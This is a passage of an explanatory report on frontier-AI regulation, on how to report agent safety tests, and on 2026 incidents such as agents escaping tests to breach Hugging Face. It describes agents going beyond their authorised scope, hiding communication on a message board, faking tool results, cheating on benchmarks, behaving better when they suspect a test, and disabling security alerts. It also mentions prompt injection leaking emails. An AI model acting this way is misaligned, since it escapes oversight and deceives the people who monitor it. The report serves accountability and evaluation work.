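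| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 | September 2026 |
| Published | Framework; transparency report at release | Same | Summaries of framework and model report, where necessary | No commitment |
| Sent to an authority | Summaries of internal-use risk, normally every three months | Same | Full framework and model report | No commitment |
| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days under the code | None |
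| Outside assessment | Disclose the extent of any | Same | Usually required under the code | Independent auditor or evaluator |
| Grounds for redaction | Trade secrets, security, public safety, other laws | Same | Commercial sensitivity, effectiveness of safeguards | Not applicable |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

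### A start-up with a browser agent

Suppose a start-up with ten employees sells a browser agent that books travel. The agent runs on a frontier model that the start-up pays a large developer to use. The start-up wrote the harness and decided to let the agent read customers' email and use their saved credit cards.

California and New York don't require a framework or a transparency report from the start-up, because it hasn't trained a frontier model. Fine-tuning the model probably wouldn't change that. The RAISE Act defines a frontier developer by the computing power the company itself has used or intends to use, and a small firm's fine-tuning wouldn't come near 10^26 operations. The start-up would still be exempt with $600 million in revenue, because the revenue test applies only to companies that are already frontier developers.

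If the start-up sells the agent in Europe, it must tell people that they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious. The AI Act's much stricter rules for "high-risk" systems apply to listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and wouldn't normally cover a travel agent. The model's developer must give the start-up technical information about the model's abilities and limits, but doesn't have to make it public.

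The developer also has to publish its framework and its transparency report on the model. Both were due before the start-up became involved, and launching the browser agent doesn't require a new report. The developer never has to test the start-up's harness.

New York's RAISE Act requires the developer to report any critical safety incident "pertaining to" its frontier model, which could include a fatal loss of control in another company's product. The start-up has the agent's logs and would probably find out first, but the Act doesn't require it to tell anyone. The developer would need a contract that requires the start-up to share that information.

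None of these frontier-AI rules requires either company to publish how often the finished agent buys the wrong ticket, what it may do without approval, or how often prompt injection succeeds against it. If an injected instruction made the agent forward a customer's emails, the leak wouldn't count as a critical safety incident. Privacy law might require the start-up to notify the customer, and consumer protection law would apply to its advertising. But a prospective buyer who wants test results for the whole agent has to ask for them.

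### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes one claim under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and another that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, a harm to the community at large. Both claims rest on laws that also apply to ordinary businesses.

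The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tests its models. OpenAI had described secure test environments and constant oversight, but the state alleges that it deliberately removed safeguards from experimental models and then, in the weeks before agents attacked Hugging Face, missed or ignored signs that they had escaped. The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. If those policies include the framework that SB 53 makes binding, the same conduct could also violate that law.

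The complaint also alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. If so, the case exposes a weakness in the reporting deadlines. They generally start when a developer discovers an incident or has reason to believe one has occurred, so a company that monitors its agents badly may report an incident well after it happens and still meet the deadline.

The state also claims that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK cautions that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The number is hard to interpret without knowing what OpenAI counted as a loss of control and how many runs it examined.

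Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state as alleging that OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The state also says OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

OpenAI denies stonewalling. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026), its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack. The state disputes that no other incident was as severe, citing an OpenAI agent that hacked into an Australian government health statistics portal in June. Pusateri also argued that the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem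 every major AI laboratory has identified. According to *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026), he cited the company's technical reports, independent reports and stronger safeguards as evidence of its openness. But detailed reports on one attack don't settle whether OpenAI withheld information about the others. No court has ruled on the allegations.

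California wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from any misconduct. The state also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total only $400,000. The court could count violations differently, for instance by the number of customers misled. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor who spoke to Myrow, thinks the suit could also produce a fuller account of what happened, because the state can demand evidence during the case. A settlement before trial might keep much of that evidence private.

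Myrow reports that 15 other states have told OpenAI to preserve its Hugging Face records, and that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has opened an inquiry into the whole industry. She warns that such inquiries can take years.

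## How to report an agent safety test

To interpret an agent safety test, an outsider needs to know what question the developer was asking, exactly which system ran, what it could do, how long and how often it ran, and how the developer scored the results. No published standard covers all of this for agents. The most thorough, STREAM, is for chemical and biological tests. Developers can reuse most of it, but they need to add details about the harness, permissions, budget, cheating and human help, because any of these can change a result substantially.

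### STREAM

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out 28 criteria for reporting a test of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. The criteria fall into six groups:

| Group | What the developer should report | What readers can't judge without it |
|---|---|---|
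| Threat relevance | The capability and threat in question, the scores that would show the capability is present or absent, an example question and answer | Whether a score is alarming |
| Construction and grading | Number of questions, answer format, who wrote the answer key, how graders worked and how often they agreed | Whether the score reflects the model or a faulty test |
| Elicitation | Model version, active safeguards, prompts, tools, computing limits | Whether a low score means a weak model or a weak effort |
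| Performance | Average or best score, margin of error, number of runs, results under other conditions | Whether a difference is due to chance |
| Baseline | Human scores, or a reason for having none and another comparison | Whether 60% is high or low |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would have changed it, likely near-term progress, time for review, disagreements | Whether the test could have affected the release |

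Some criteria are alternatives. For example, a developer either describes the people it compared the model with or explains why it made no such comparison. Most criteria award half a point for meeting a minimum requirement and one point for meeting the full requirement. For the criterion on model version, the minimum is to state whether the tested model was the one released and which safeguards it had. If the developer tested an earlier version, full credit also requires an estimate of how much it differs in ability from the released model. McCaslin and colleagues think outsiders can't properly scrutinise a report that falls short of full marks. None of the three reports that Reed and colleagues graded came near full marks.

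The criteria on interpretation help readers see whether the developer took its own test seriously. A developer should say which results would have led it to rate the risk higher, and whether it committed to this before the test, either publicly or by telling a credible outsider. Without that commitment, it could raise the threshold after seeing a worrying score. It should also say how long its safety team had to consider the results before launch, because a test that ended the night before had little chance of stopping the launch.

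STREAM comes with a three-page fill-in-the-blank template for developers. The first part covers what all the tests share, such as the threats, model versions and usual elicitation methods. The second part covers the details of each test. This division would suit agents well, since developers often run many tests in one harness and would have to describe that harness only once. When McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers, they found that a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria.

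STREAM also lets developers withhold details that are too dangerous or sensitive to publish. A developer can black out parts of an example question, as long as readers can still see how hard it is. For larger omissions, the developer gives the details to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and includes that party's statement about them in the report. For instance, an institute could confirm that a developer tried hard to get around its own safeguards, without revealing the methods that worked. The developer loses no points for the omission, but readers have to trust the independent party's judgement.

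STREAM, like the disclosure scores for 2025, grades how well a developer describes its tests, not how good the tests are. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it for benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. They warn that it isn't sufficient for red teaming, in which testers look for ways to make a system misbehave, or for studies of how much a model helps human participants.

A few of the criteria mention agents. They cover reporting the number of subtasks, what counts as success, the scaffold, the tools and a high-level description of the environment. None concerns cheating, evaluation awareness or people stepping in during a run. McCaslin and colleagues expected extending STREAM to areas such as cybersecurity to be relatively straightforward. But GovAI, the research centre where two of them work, still presents *STREAM (ChemBio)* as "initially focusing" on chemical and biological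 benchmarks, and no version for agents or other risks appears to have come out.

### Other reporting formats

STREAM helps people write or grade a single report, but a reader may also want to compare results from several sources. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that gathers published results and flags missing information automatically. The system traces each score to the exact subset of questions and scoring rule behind it. For example, it shows that GPT-5's reported score of 0.994 on "MATH" refers to the advanced questions in a smaller set called MATH-500.

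Reuel and colleagues applied the system to about 102,000 results from 5,816 models. They found that 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time.

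An Evaluation Card is useful even when partly empty, whereas STREAM treats any gap as a serious failing. Evaluation Cards are more likely to spread because developers don't have to fill in another form. But their reproducibility check relies mainly on settings such as the prompt template and maximum output length. A developer could supply all of these without revealing whether the agent had internet access.

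Auditors also need good records of what an agent did. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes an Auditability Card, a short document like a model card. The paper argues that an auditor must be able to establish what happened and in what context, whether it broke a policy, who or what was responsible, and whether the record is trustworthy. A missing field can make one of these questions impossible to answer. For example, if a log doesn't record approvals, its other details won't show whether the agent had permission to send an email.

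Nian and colleagues also grade how well a log resists tampering. Their scale runs from logs that anyone with access can change unnoticed to logs with digital signatures that let an outsider confirm the entries are unchanged. Testers can use this scale in their reports to describe the transcripts behind their figures. In the experiments by Nian and colleagues, checking each action in advance and keeping a tamper-evident record added a median delay of only 8.3 milliseconds, so the delay isn't a good reason to keep poor records.

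A test report also goes out of date as the developer fixes problems. Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose a Hazard-Aware System Card, a continuously updated record of a system's safety and security. Each fixed safety flaw would get an AI Safety Hazard (ASH) ID, much as publicly known security flaws in software get CVE numbers. A customer could then check whether its version of an agent includes a particular fix. The card is more useful for tracking a product after release than for explaining how a test worked.

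*What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), is the Canadian AI Safety Institute's contribution to a series by an international network of such bodies. It offers general advice rather than a checklist, but it adds two useful points to STREAM. Evaluators should disclose conflicts of interest and decide separately what to tell the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the system's developer. For example, the developer might need a full account of a vulnerability that would be dangerous to publish.

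Some reporting lists are written specifically for agents. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists six things to report: the exact model, the harness, the environment, separate categories of outcome, results from repeated trials, and archived records of actions. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists settings in more detail, from time limits to how the harness handles errors.

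Current practice is far from these standards. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) examined 102 agent safety evaluations published between January 2025 and September 2026. None reported everything needed to work out how an agent's risk of leaving its permitted scope builds up over repeated attempts.

### The checkpoint and its safeguards

A developer should identify the exact checkpoint it tested, because a model can change during training and after release under the same name. A date or version number is enough. Without one, readers can't tell whether the result applies to the model they are using, and an outsider who gets a different result can't tell whether the developer made a mistake.

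The developer should also say which safeguards were on during the test. Otherwise, readers may credit a model with good judgement when a filter blocked its bad decisions. A test with the filters off shows what might happen if someone gets around them. Removing safeguards doesn't always raise scores on tests of dangerous capabilities. McCaslin and colleagues mention an OpenAI report in which the version with safeguards scored higher on two chemical and biological tests than the version without them.

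A report can easily omit which safeguards were on during a test. In its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol "without production safeguards" went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, and that Astra did so in 0% of cases. That sentence doesn't make clear whether Astra also ran without those safeguards. If Astra had them on, some of the improvement might be due to the safeguards rather than the model.

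The announcement's 48% figure also needs explaining, because the system card gives 55.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol at the highest reasoning setting in what appears to be the same test. The 48% may be an average across settings, or it may be based on a different rule for what counts as an attack. Both figures could be correct, but readers need to know the reasoning setting and the scoring rule to reconcile them.

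### The harness

The clearest evidence of how much a harness can affect a score comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games in which the player must work out the rules without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, reports two scores for Astra. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, where it had to decide what to write down in its notes and carry forward. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserved the model's private reasoning between moves and condensed long histories.

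The two headline scores also come from different reasoning settings, "max" for the lower one and "high" for the higher one. But nearly all of the gap comes from the harness. With reasoning set to "max" in both harnesses, Astra scored 62.7% in one and 98.6% in the other. Even with reasoning turned off, it scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter.

OpenAI had already found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest parts of the history once it passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

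Leaving out the harness led to a misleading comparison between the two models. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness. This was still far better than Sol, but about 40% of the apparent gain came from the change of harness.

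A poor harness is also a form of weak elicitation, so it can make a dangerous model look safe. For example, a model might fail a hacking test because the harness keeps deleting what it has learned about the network, and then succeed when a criminal runs it in a better harness.

Evaluators disagree about which harness to use. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents, runs every model in the same simple harness. It argues that a score from a commercial product partly reflects that product's engineering, and that nobody can reproduce the score once the product is updated. OpenAI recommends the settings it uses in its own products because they match real use.

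A shared harness is better for comparing models, while the product's own harness is better for predicting how the product will behave. A developer releasing an agent should test it in the harness it will ship with, and ideally in a shared one as well. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score and labels them.

The report should give the harness's name and version and describe how it handles long histories, when it retries a failed step, and what makes it stop. Publishing the code is even better. If the harness is confidential, an outside evaluator could at least confirm which version ran.

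### Tools, permissions and network access

If an agent has no tool for deleting files, a test will find no deletions, whether or not the agent is careful. Reports should therefore list the agent's tools, the accounts and passwords it could use, and the actions that needed approval. They should also state whether the test involved real people or live systems.

Developers should count attempts to go out of scope separately from successes. Bouke expresses the chance that an agent goes out of scope on a given attempt at a task as *e* = *a* × *b*, where *a* is the chance that it tries and *b* is the chance that the environment lets it succeed. One agent might try 10% of the time but meet a barrier that stops nine tries in ten, while another tries only 1% of the time but meets no barrier. Both go out of scope 1% of the time, but the first would be much more dangerous if a customer removed the barrier.

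Bouke points out that the two factors can influence each other. For example, an agent might give up after a barrier blocks it, or look for another way through. Readers therefore can't use the two numbers to predict exactly what would happen in a different environment, but they can tell whether a good result depended mostly on the agent's restraint or on the barrier.

Bouke examined 22 reported incidents involving agents, and in 20 of them the environment allowed the agent to do something out of scope. In some of these incidents, models reached real companies even though the test environment was supposed to prevent it. Testers should therefore report how they confirmed that an agent had no internet access, not only that they intended it to have none.

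The tasks need a similar explanation, especially if some are impossible to complete within the rules. Using developers' figures, Bouke estimates that agents coordinated out of scope about 47 times as often on tasks they never solved as on tasks they solved, so a developer could lower its overall rate by adding easy tasks. Reporting results separately for possible and impossible tasks would prevent this.

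### Time, tokens and attempts

The longer an agent runs, the more chances it has to succeed and to do harm. So a report should give the limits on time, attempts or actions, and tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). It should also state how much reasoning the model used.

Bouke provides a way to calculate the effect of the limit. On each attempt, an agent may finish the task, stop safely, go out of scope or continue. If the chances stay the same throughout, the probability that it has gone out of scope within *K* attempts is:

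*F*(*K*) = (*e* / *h*) × [1 − (1 − *h*)^*K*]

Here *e* is the chance of going out of scope on one attempt, and *h* is the chance that the run ends on that attempt for any reason. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of going out of scope and a 1% chance of finishing the task on each attempt, and never stops voluntarily. The probability of going out of scope is about 9% with a limit of 10 attempts and 43% with a limit of 100, so a developer could truthfully report either figure for the same agent.

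If the agent also has an 8% chance on each attempt of stopping and telling the user that it can't do the task, the probability that it goes out of scope within 100 attempts falls from 43% to 10%, even though its chance of doing so on any one attempt is unchanged. How often an agent gives up can therefore matter as much as how often it breaks rules.

Real agents may behave differently as they run out of time, so the formula may not reliably predict results under another limit. Developers should say whether the agent knew its limit. They should also record the attempt on which each run ended, so that others can see how the risk changed from one attempt to the next.

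Reports should count runs that hit the time limit separately from other failures. In 79 of the 102 evaluations that Bouke examined, the evaluators combined the two. If an agent was still trying to hack a server when time ran out, the run doesn't show that the agent can't hack it or that it would have stopped trying.

### The number of runs and the margin of error

The UK's AI Security Institute reported that one checkpoint completed a test in 3 of 10 runs and another in 6 of 10. With so few runs, chance could easily produce that difference, so it is weak evidence that the second checkpoint is more capable.

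A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. The Wilson interval is a good choice for small samples:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

In this formula, *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of runs, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 11 to 60% for 3 of 10 runs and about 31 to 83% for 6 of 10.

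The two intervals overlap a lot, but overlap alone doesn't prove that there is no difference. Fisher's exact test, which compares the two results directly, gives a p-value of about 0.37. If the two checkpoints were equally capable, a gap of at least three runs would still occur more than a third of the time. Both checkpoints can sometimes complete the test, but these results are weak evidence that one is better. With 30 and 60 successes out of 100 runs each, the intervals would be about 22 to 40% and 50 to 69%, and the difference would be clear.

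The number of runs is especially important for a rate of zero, like the one OpenAI announced for Astra. If an agent misbehaves in none of 20 runs, the Wilson interval still reaches about 16%, compared with about 0.4% for none of 1,000 runs. How many runs an outside check needs depends on how rare the behaviour is and how much harm it could do.

A report should give the number of tasks and the number of runs per task, not just the total number of runs, because repeating a task provides different evidence from trying new ones. The Canadian institute gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% interval of 74 to 89%. That interval describes how the model might do on other, similar questions. Ten runs of one hacking task show how an agent does on that task but very little about hacking in general.

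### Cheating, safe stops and human help

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on how testers treat cheating. METR (2026) tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

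METR usually counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding those attempts raised the estimate to 71 hours, but the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the longest tasks had no data left. Counting them as successes gave an estimate of over 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure.

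METR published all three results and said that none was a robust measurement. It based its judgment that the model wasn't far ahead of others mainly on OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend. Other evaluators should do the same when cheating is common. If METR had published only the 11.3-hour result, readers would have seen a reasonable-looking number and no sign of how fragile it was.

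A report should define cheating, say how testers looked for it, and give the number of runs affected. It should also quote the instructions the agent received, since METR believes the wording can influence how often models cheat. Cheating may be the most important finding in a safety test, because an agent that alters its own test results might also falsify a report to its user.

Developers should also distinguish an agent that fails from one that decides to stop. Only 26 of the evaluations in Bouke's audit treated safe stopping as a separate outcome. Bouke cites ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks that agents can pass only by cheating, where letting agents abandon a task reduced cheating from 54% to 9%. A report that omits whether agents had this option could make two similar models look very different.

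*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends separating what an agent attempted, what it technically completed, what it did within policy, and what someone else verified. A single success rate does not show which of these happened. For the flight-booking agent, a report would state whether it tried to change the booking, whether it succeeded, whether the customer approved the higher fare, and whether the airline confirmed the change.

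Human help can affect any of these outcomes. If a person approved every payment during a test, a low rate of bad payments may be due to that person's judgement. If staff restarted the agent whenever it got stuck, the results may overstate how well the agent works alone. Reports should include who could intervene, how often they did, and what they changed.

The order of events matters too. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that changed the content of an email after a policy check blocked it, then tried again and got a person's approval. If the record contains only the final email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent corrected a mistake or found a way around the policy.

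### Signs of evaluation awareness

METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment. Developers who see such reasoning should report how often it occurred and how they searched for it, because searching transcripts for words such as "test" could give a very different count from having a second model read them. If the testers couldn't see the model's reasoning, they should say so.

It helps to compare the results of runs with and without signs that the agent suspects a test. If the agent behaves much better when it mentions a test, its behaviour in real use may be worse than the average suggests. This comparison is only a rough guide, because an agent can suspect a test without writing it down, and unusual tasks may cause both suspicion and misbehaviour.

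METR warns that if future models show far fewer undesirable tendencies, the reason may be that they have learned to avoid detection. It was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly obvious and that OpenAI had found and reported it. METR also says that finding out whether models are getting better at evading a company's monitoring requires deep access to internal systems, so a traditional pre-release test can't establish it.

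### The tested system and the released one

Developers often finish testing before they finish the product. They may then change the model, add a tool or give the agent broader permissions. They should list these changes in the report and explain how each might affect the results. For example, a new monitoring system can make the product safer than the test suggests, while access to a customer's email can make it more dangerous.

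Readers should also know who ran the test and what influence the developer had over the report. METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol does this well. It explains that OpenAI had to approve the post and could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result of the review, but still tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

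### One test reported twice

Imagine a company that sells an agent for clearing unused files out of a business's cloud storage. The user assigns it a folder and tells it how much space to free. The company announces:

> In safety testing, our agent deleted no files outside its assigned folder in 99% of runs.

A full report of the same test might look like this:

| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the agent delete files outside its assigned folder, especially when it can't free enough space inside it? |
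| Model | Checkpoint of 3 September 2026, medium reasoning; same as the released model |
| Harness | Product harness, version 2.4; keeps the model's reasoning and summarises long histories |
| Tools and permissions | Can list, read, move and delete files, and message the user. The agent's account could delete files only in the assigned folder and one shared folder |
| Network | No internet access; staff tried to connect from inside the test environment and failed |
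| Safeguards | Folder permissions on; the product's deletion monitor off |
| Tasks | 40 simulated storage accounts. In 10 of them, the assigned folder held too few unused files to meet the target |
| Budget | 60 actions and 200,000 tokens per run; the agent knew the action limit |
| Runs | 10 per task, 400 in total |
| Outcomes | 284 runs met the target within the rules; 62 stopped and told the user why; 44 reached the limit; 6 falsified the amount of space freed; 4 deleted files outside the folder (1%, 95% interval 0.4 to 2.5%) |
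| Blocked attempts | In 24 of the other 396 runs, permissions blocked an attempt to delete files outside the folder. All 28 runs with an attempt, successful or blocked, involved impossible tasks (28% of 100 runs, interval 20 to 37%) |
| Scoring | A script compared all files before and after each run. Falsified results counted as failures. A person read the transcripts of all 28 runs with an attempt and 50 others |
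| Evaluation awareness | On impossible tasks, the agent's reasoning mentioned a possible test in 20 runs. It tried to leave the folder in 2 of those runs and in 26 of the other 80 |
| Human help | None during runs. A second model played the user and refused any request to delete files elsewhere. Staff repeated three runs after the simulator crashed |
| Standard set in advance | Delay the release if more than 2% of runs delete files outside the folder |
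| Differences from the product | The released agent can delete files in every folder by default; its deletion monitor is on |
| Evaluator | The company's own staff; no outside check |

The announcement is accurate but gives the wrong impression. When the agent couldn't finish its task within the rules, it tried to break them in more than a quarter of runs. Folder permissions stopped 24 of those 28 attempts, but customers who keep the default settings won't have that protection. The deletion monitor might catch the attempts instead, but the company didn't test it.

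The agent also passed the company's standard less clearly than it might seem from the 1% figure, because the interval extends above 2%. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the formula treats all runs as independent, but every attempt came from the same ten tasks. Another reason for caution is that the agent tried to leave the folder much less often in runs where it mentioned a test.

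A customer who read only the announcement might install the agent with its default settings, because only the full report shows the need to limit its access to a single folder first.

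## How to report incidents and internal use

Developers need to report incidents and internal use separately from a model's release, because a system card describes a model only as it was at launch. Some of the most serious agent incidents of 2026 happened during training or testing, and the worst mainly involved a model that OpenAI never intended to release. In the two best-documented cases, the companies told the public within a week of understanding what had happened, but took between nine days and three months to find out.

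### What a system card misses

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a hacking test inside OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 95% of them ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. A system card for GPT-5.6 Sol would therefore cover few of them.

The behaviour had started in training two months earlier. According to OpenAI's technical report on the breach, some agents in May had tasks they couldn't finish without files from the internet. They began leaving notes for one another in an internal store of software packages. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about level during the run, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.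 Tests of the final checkpoint can't show how the behaviour changed during training.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into three real organisations during hacking tests. The tests ran in an environment supplied by a partner company, Irregular. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. A system card would be unlikely to mention a fault like this, since nobody knew about it.

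Outside testers can cause incidents too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a case that the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. During one of the institute's tests, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet, which the testers had deliberately let it access.

### How long disclosure took

The dates below come from the companies' own accounts.

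| Event | When it happened | When the company knew | When it told those affected | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents use other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials during training | 13 to 26 May | A team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access around 26 May | No date given | By 26 August |
| OpenAI agents gain administrator control of the internal software store | 26 June | 5 July, after a first alert on 27 June | 6 July (told the software's maker about the flaw) | By 26 August |
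| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July, after an alert on 19 July | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face; 21 July from OpenAI |
| Claude models break into three organisations | From April | 23 to 24 July | 27 July; still trying to reach one on 30 July | 30 July |

Both companies moved fairly quickly once they understood what had happened, but they took longer to notice it. Hugging Face had already caught the intrusion, stopped it and reported it to law enforcement without knowing whose agents were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

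Anthropic found its incidents in a review that it began because of OpenAI's announcement. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar noted that the earliest incident had gone undetected for about three months. The office added that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught it.

It is also hard to say when a company "knew". On 27 June, OpenAI's responders traced suspicious network activity to the hacking test and saw that agents were using the software store as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, responders took the store offline after finding that agents had taken control of it. But OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response still didn't grasp that the message board existed or why it mattered. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back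 on the internet the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. A report that gave 20 July as the date of discovery would hide them. Since legal reporting deadlines generally run from discovery, companies should give separate dates for when the first alert came, when someone first understood it, and when a person with the power to stop the work found out.

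### What the companies published

In its 38-page technical report, OpenAI gives a timeline that is often accurate to the minute, explains how the agents got out, and admits that earlier signals could have triggered a faster response. The report also covers near misses. In one, agents planted a doctored file in the software store under a trusted name, but OpenAI found no evidence that any other system had run it.

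Anthropic's post is much shorter but gives a better account of how many runs the incidents came from. The company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found six in which it broke into real systems, or about one in 23,500. OpenAI's report has no comparable figure for the Hugging Face breach. Wijk and colleagues give the number of agents launched only as "tens of thousands" and note that OpenAI removed some quantitative details.

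However, Anthropic's figure leaves out near misses. The post doesn't say how many runs reached the internet without breaking into anything. It also doesn't explain how Anthropic searched so many transcripts, so readers can't judge how many incidents the search might have missed.

Early explanations can also change. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to "a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment. In a later assessment, it conceded that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a faulty hacking task with no permitted solution.

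OpenAI's account changed as well. The company first blamed GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release" model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). In August, OpenAI described the second model as a research prototype with no planned release. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* lists other updates, such as OpenAI's statement that agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services. Dubach argues that such changes don't mean public reporting has failed if the company dates its corrections and makes them openly.

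OpenAI's short accounts of individual cases, such as the agent that disabled security alerts, suit near misses that don't justify a 38-page investigation.

### The outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They published their findings on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's report. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

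The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did. Companies therefore can't count on agents to report each other.

The evidence grew much larger over three visits. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more, which its staff had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test whether this set was complete, the investigators randomly sampled 100 messages from the message board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They could trace only three of the 15 messages about Hugging Face. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the set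 held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

OpenAI then ran a simple search for any agent that had used the board and provided about 1,200 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set. This time the investigators traced 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action that had posted them. They also discovered that agents had faked the results of some of their own tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts. The fakes were small experiments and easy to spot, but the investigators would have missed them if they had stopped after the second visit. Any outside investigator could use the same sampling test to check whether a company has handed over most of the record.

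The three investigators couldn't read this much material in six days. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had AI agents search and summarise them. The agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, but one agent left out a large amount of data when drawing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

The analysis agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an analysis agent didn't make clear that an attacker had disguised malicious code as a routine change. The investigators saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, but weren't confident they would have noticed.

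Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, called the result "not exactly a complete study". It quoted Greenblatt's remark that the analysis agents' work was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". The criticism is fair, although most of the evidence for it comes from the investigators themselves.

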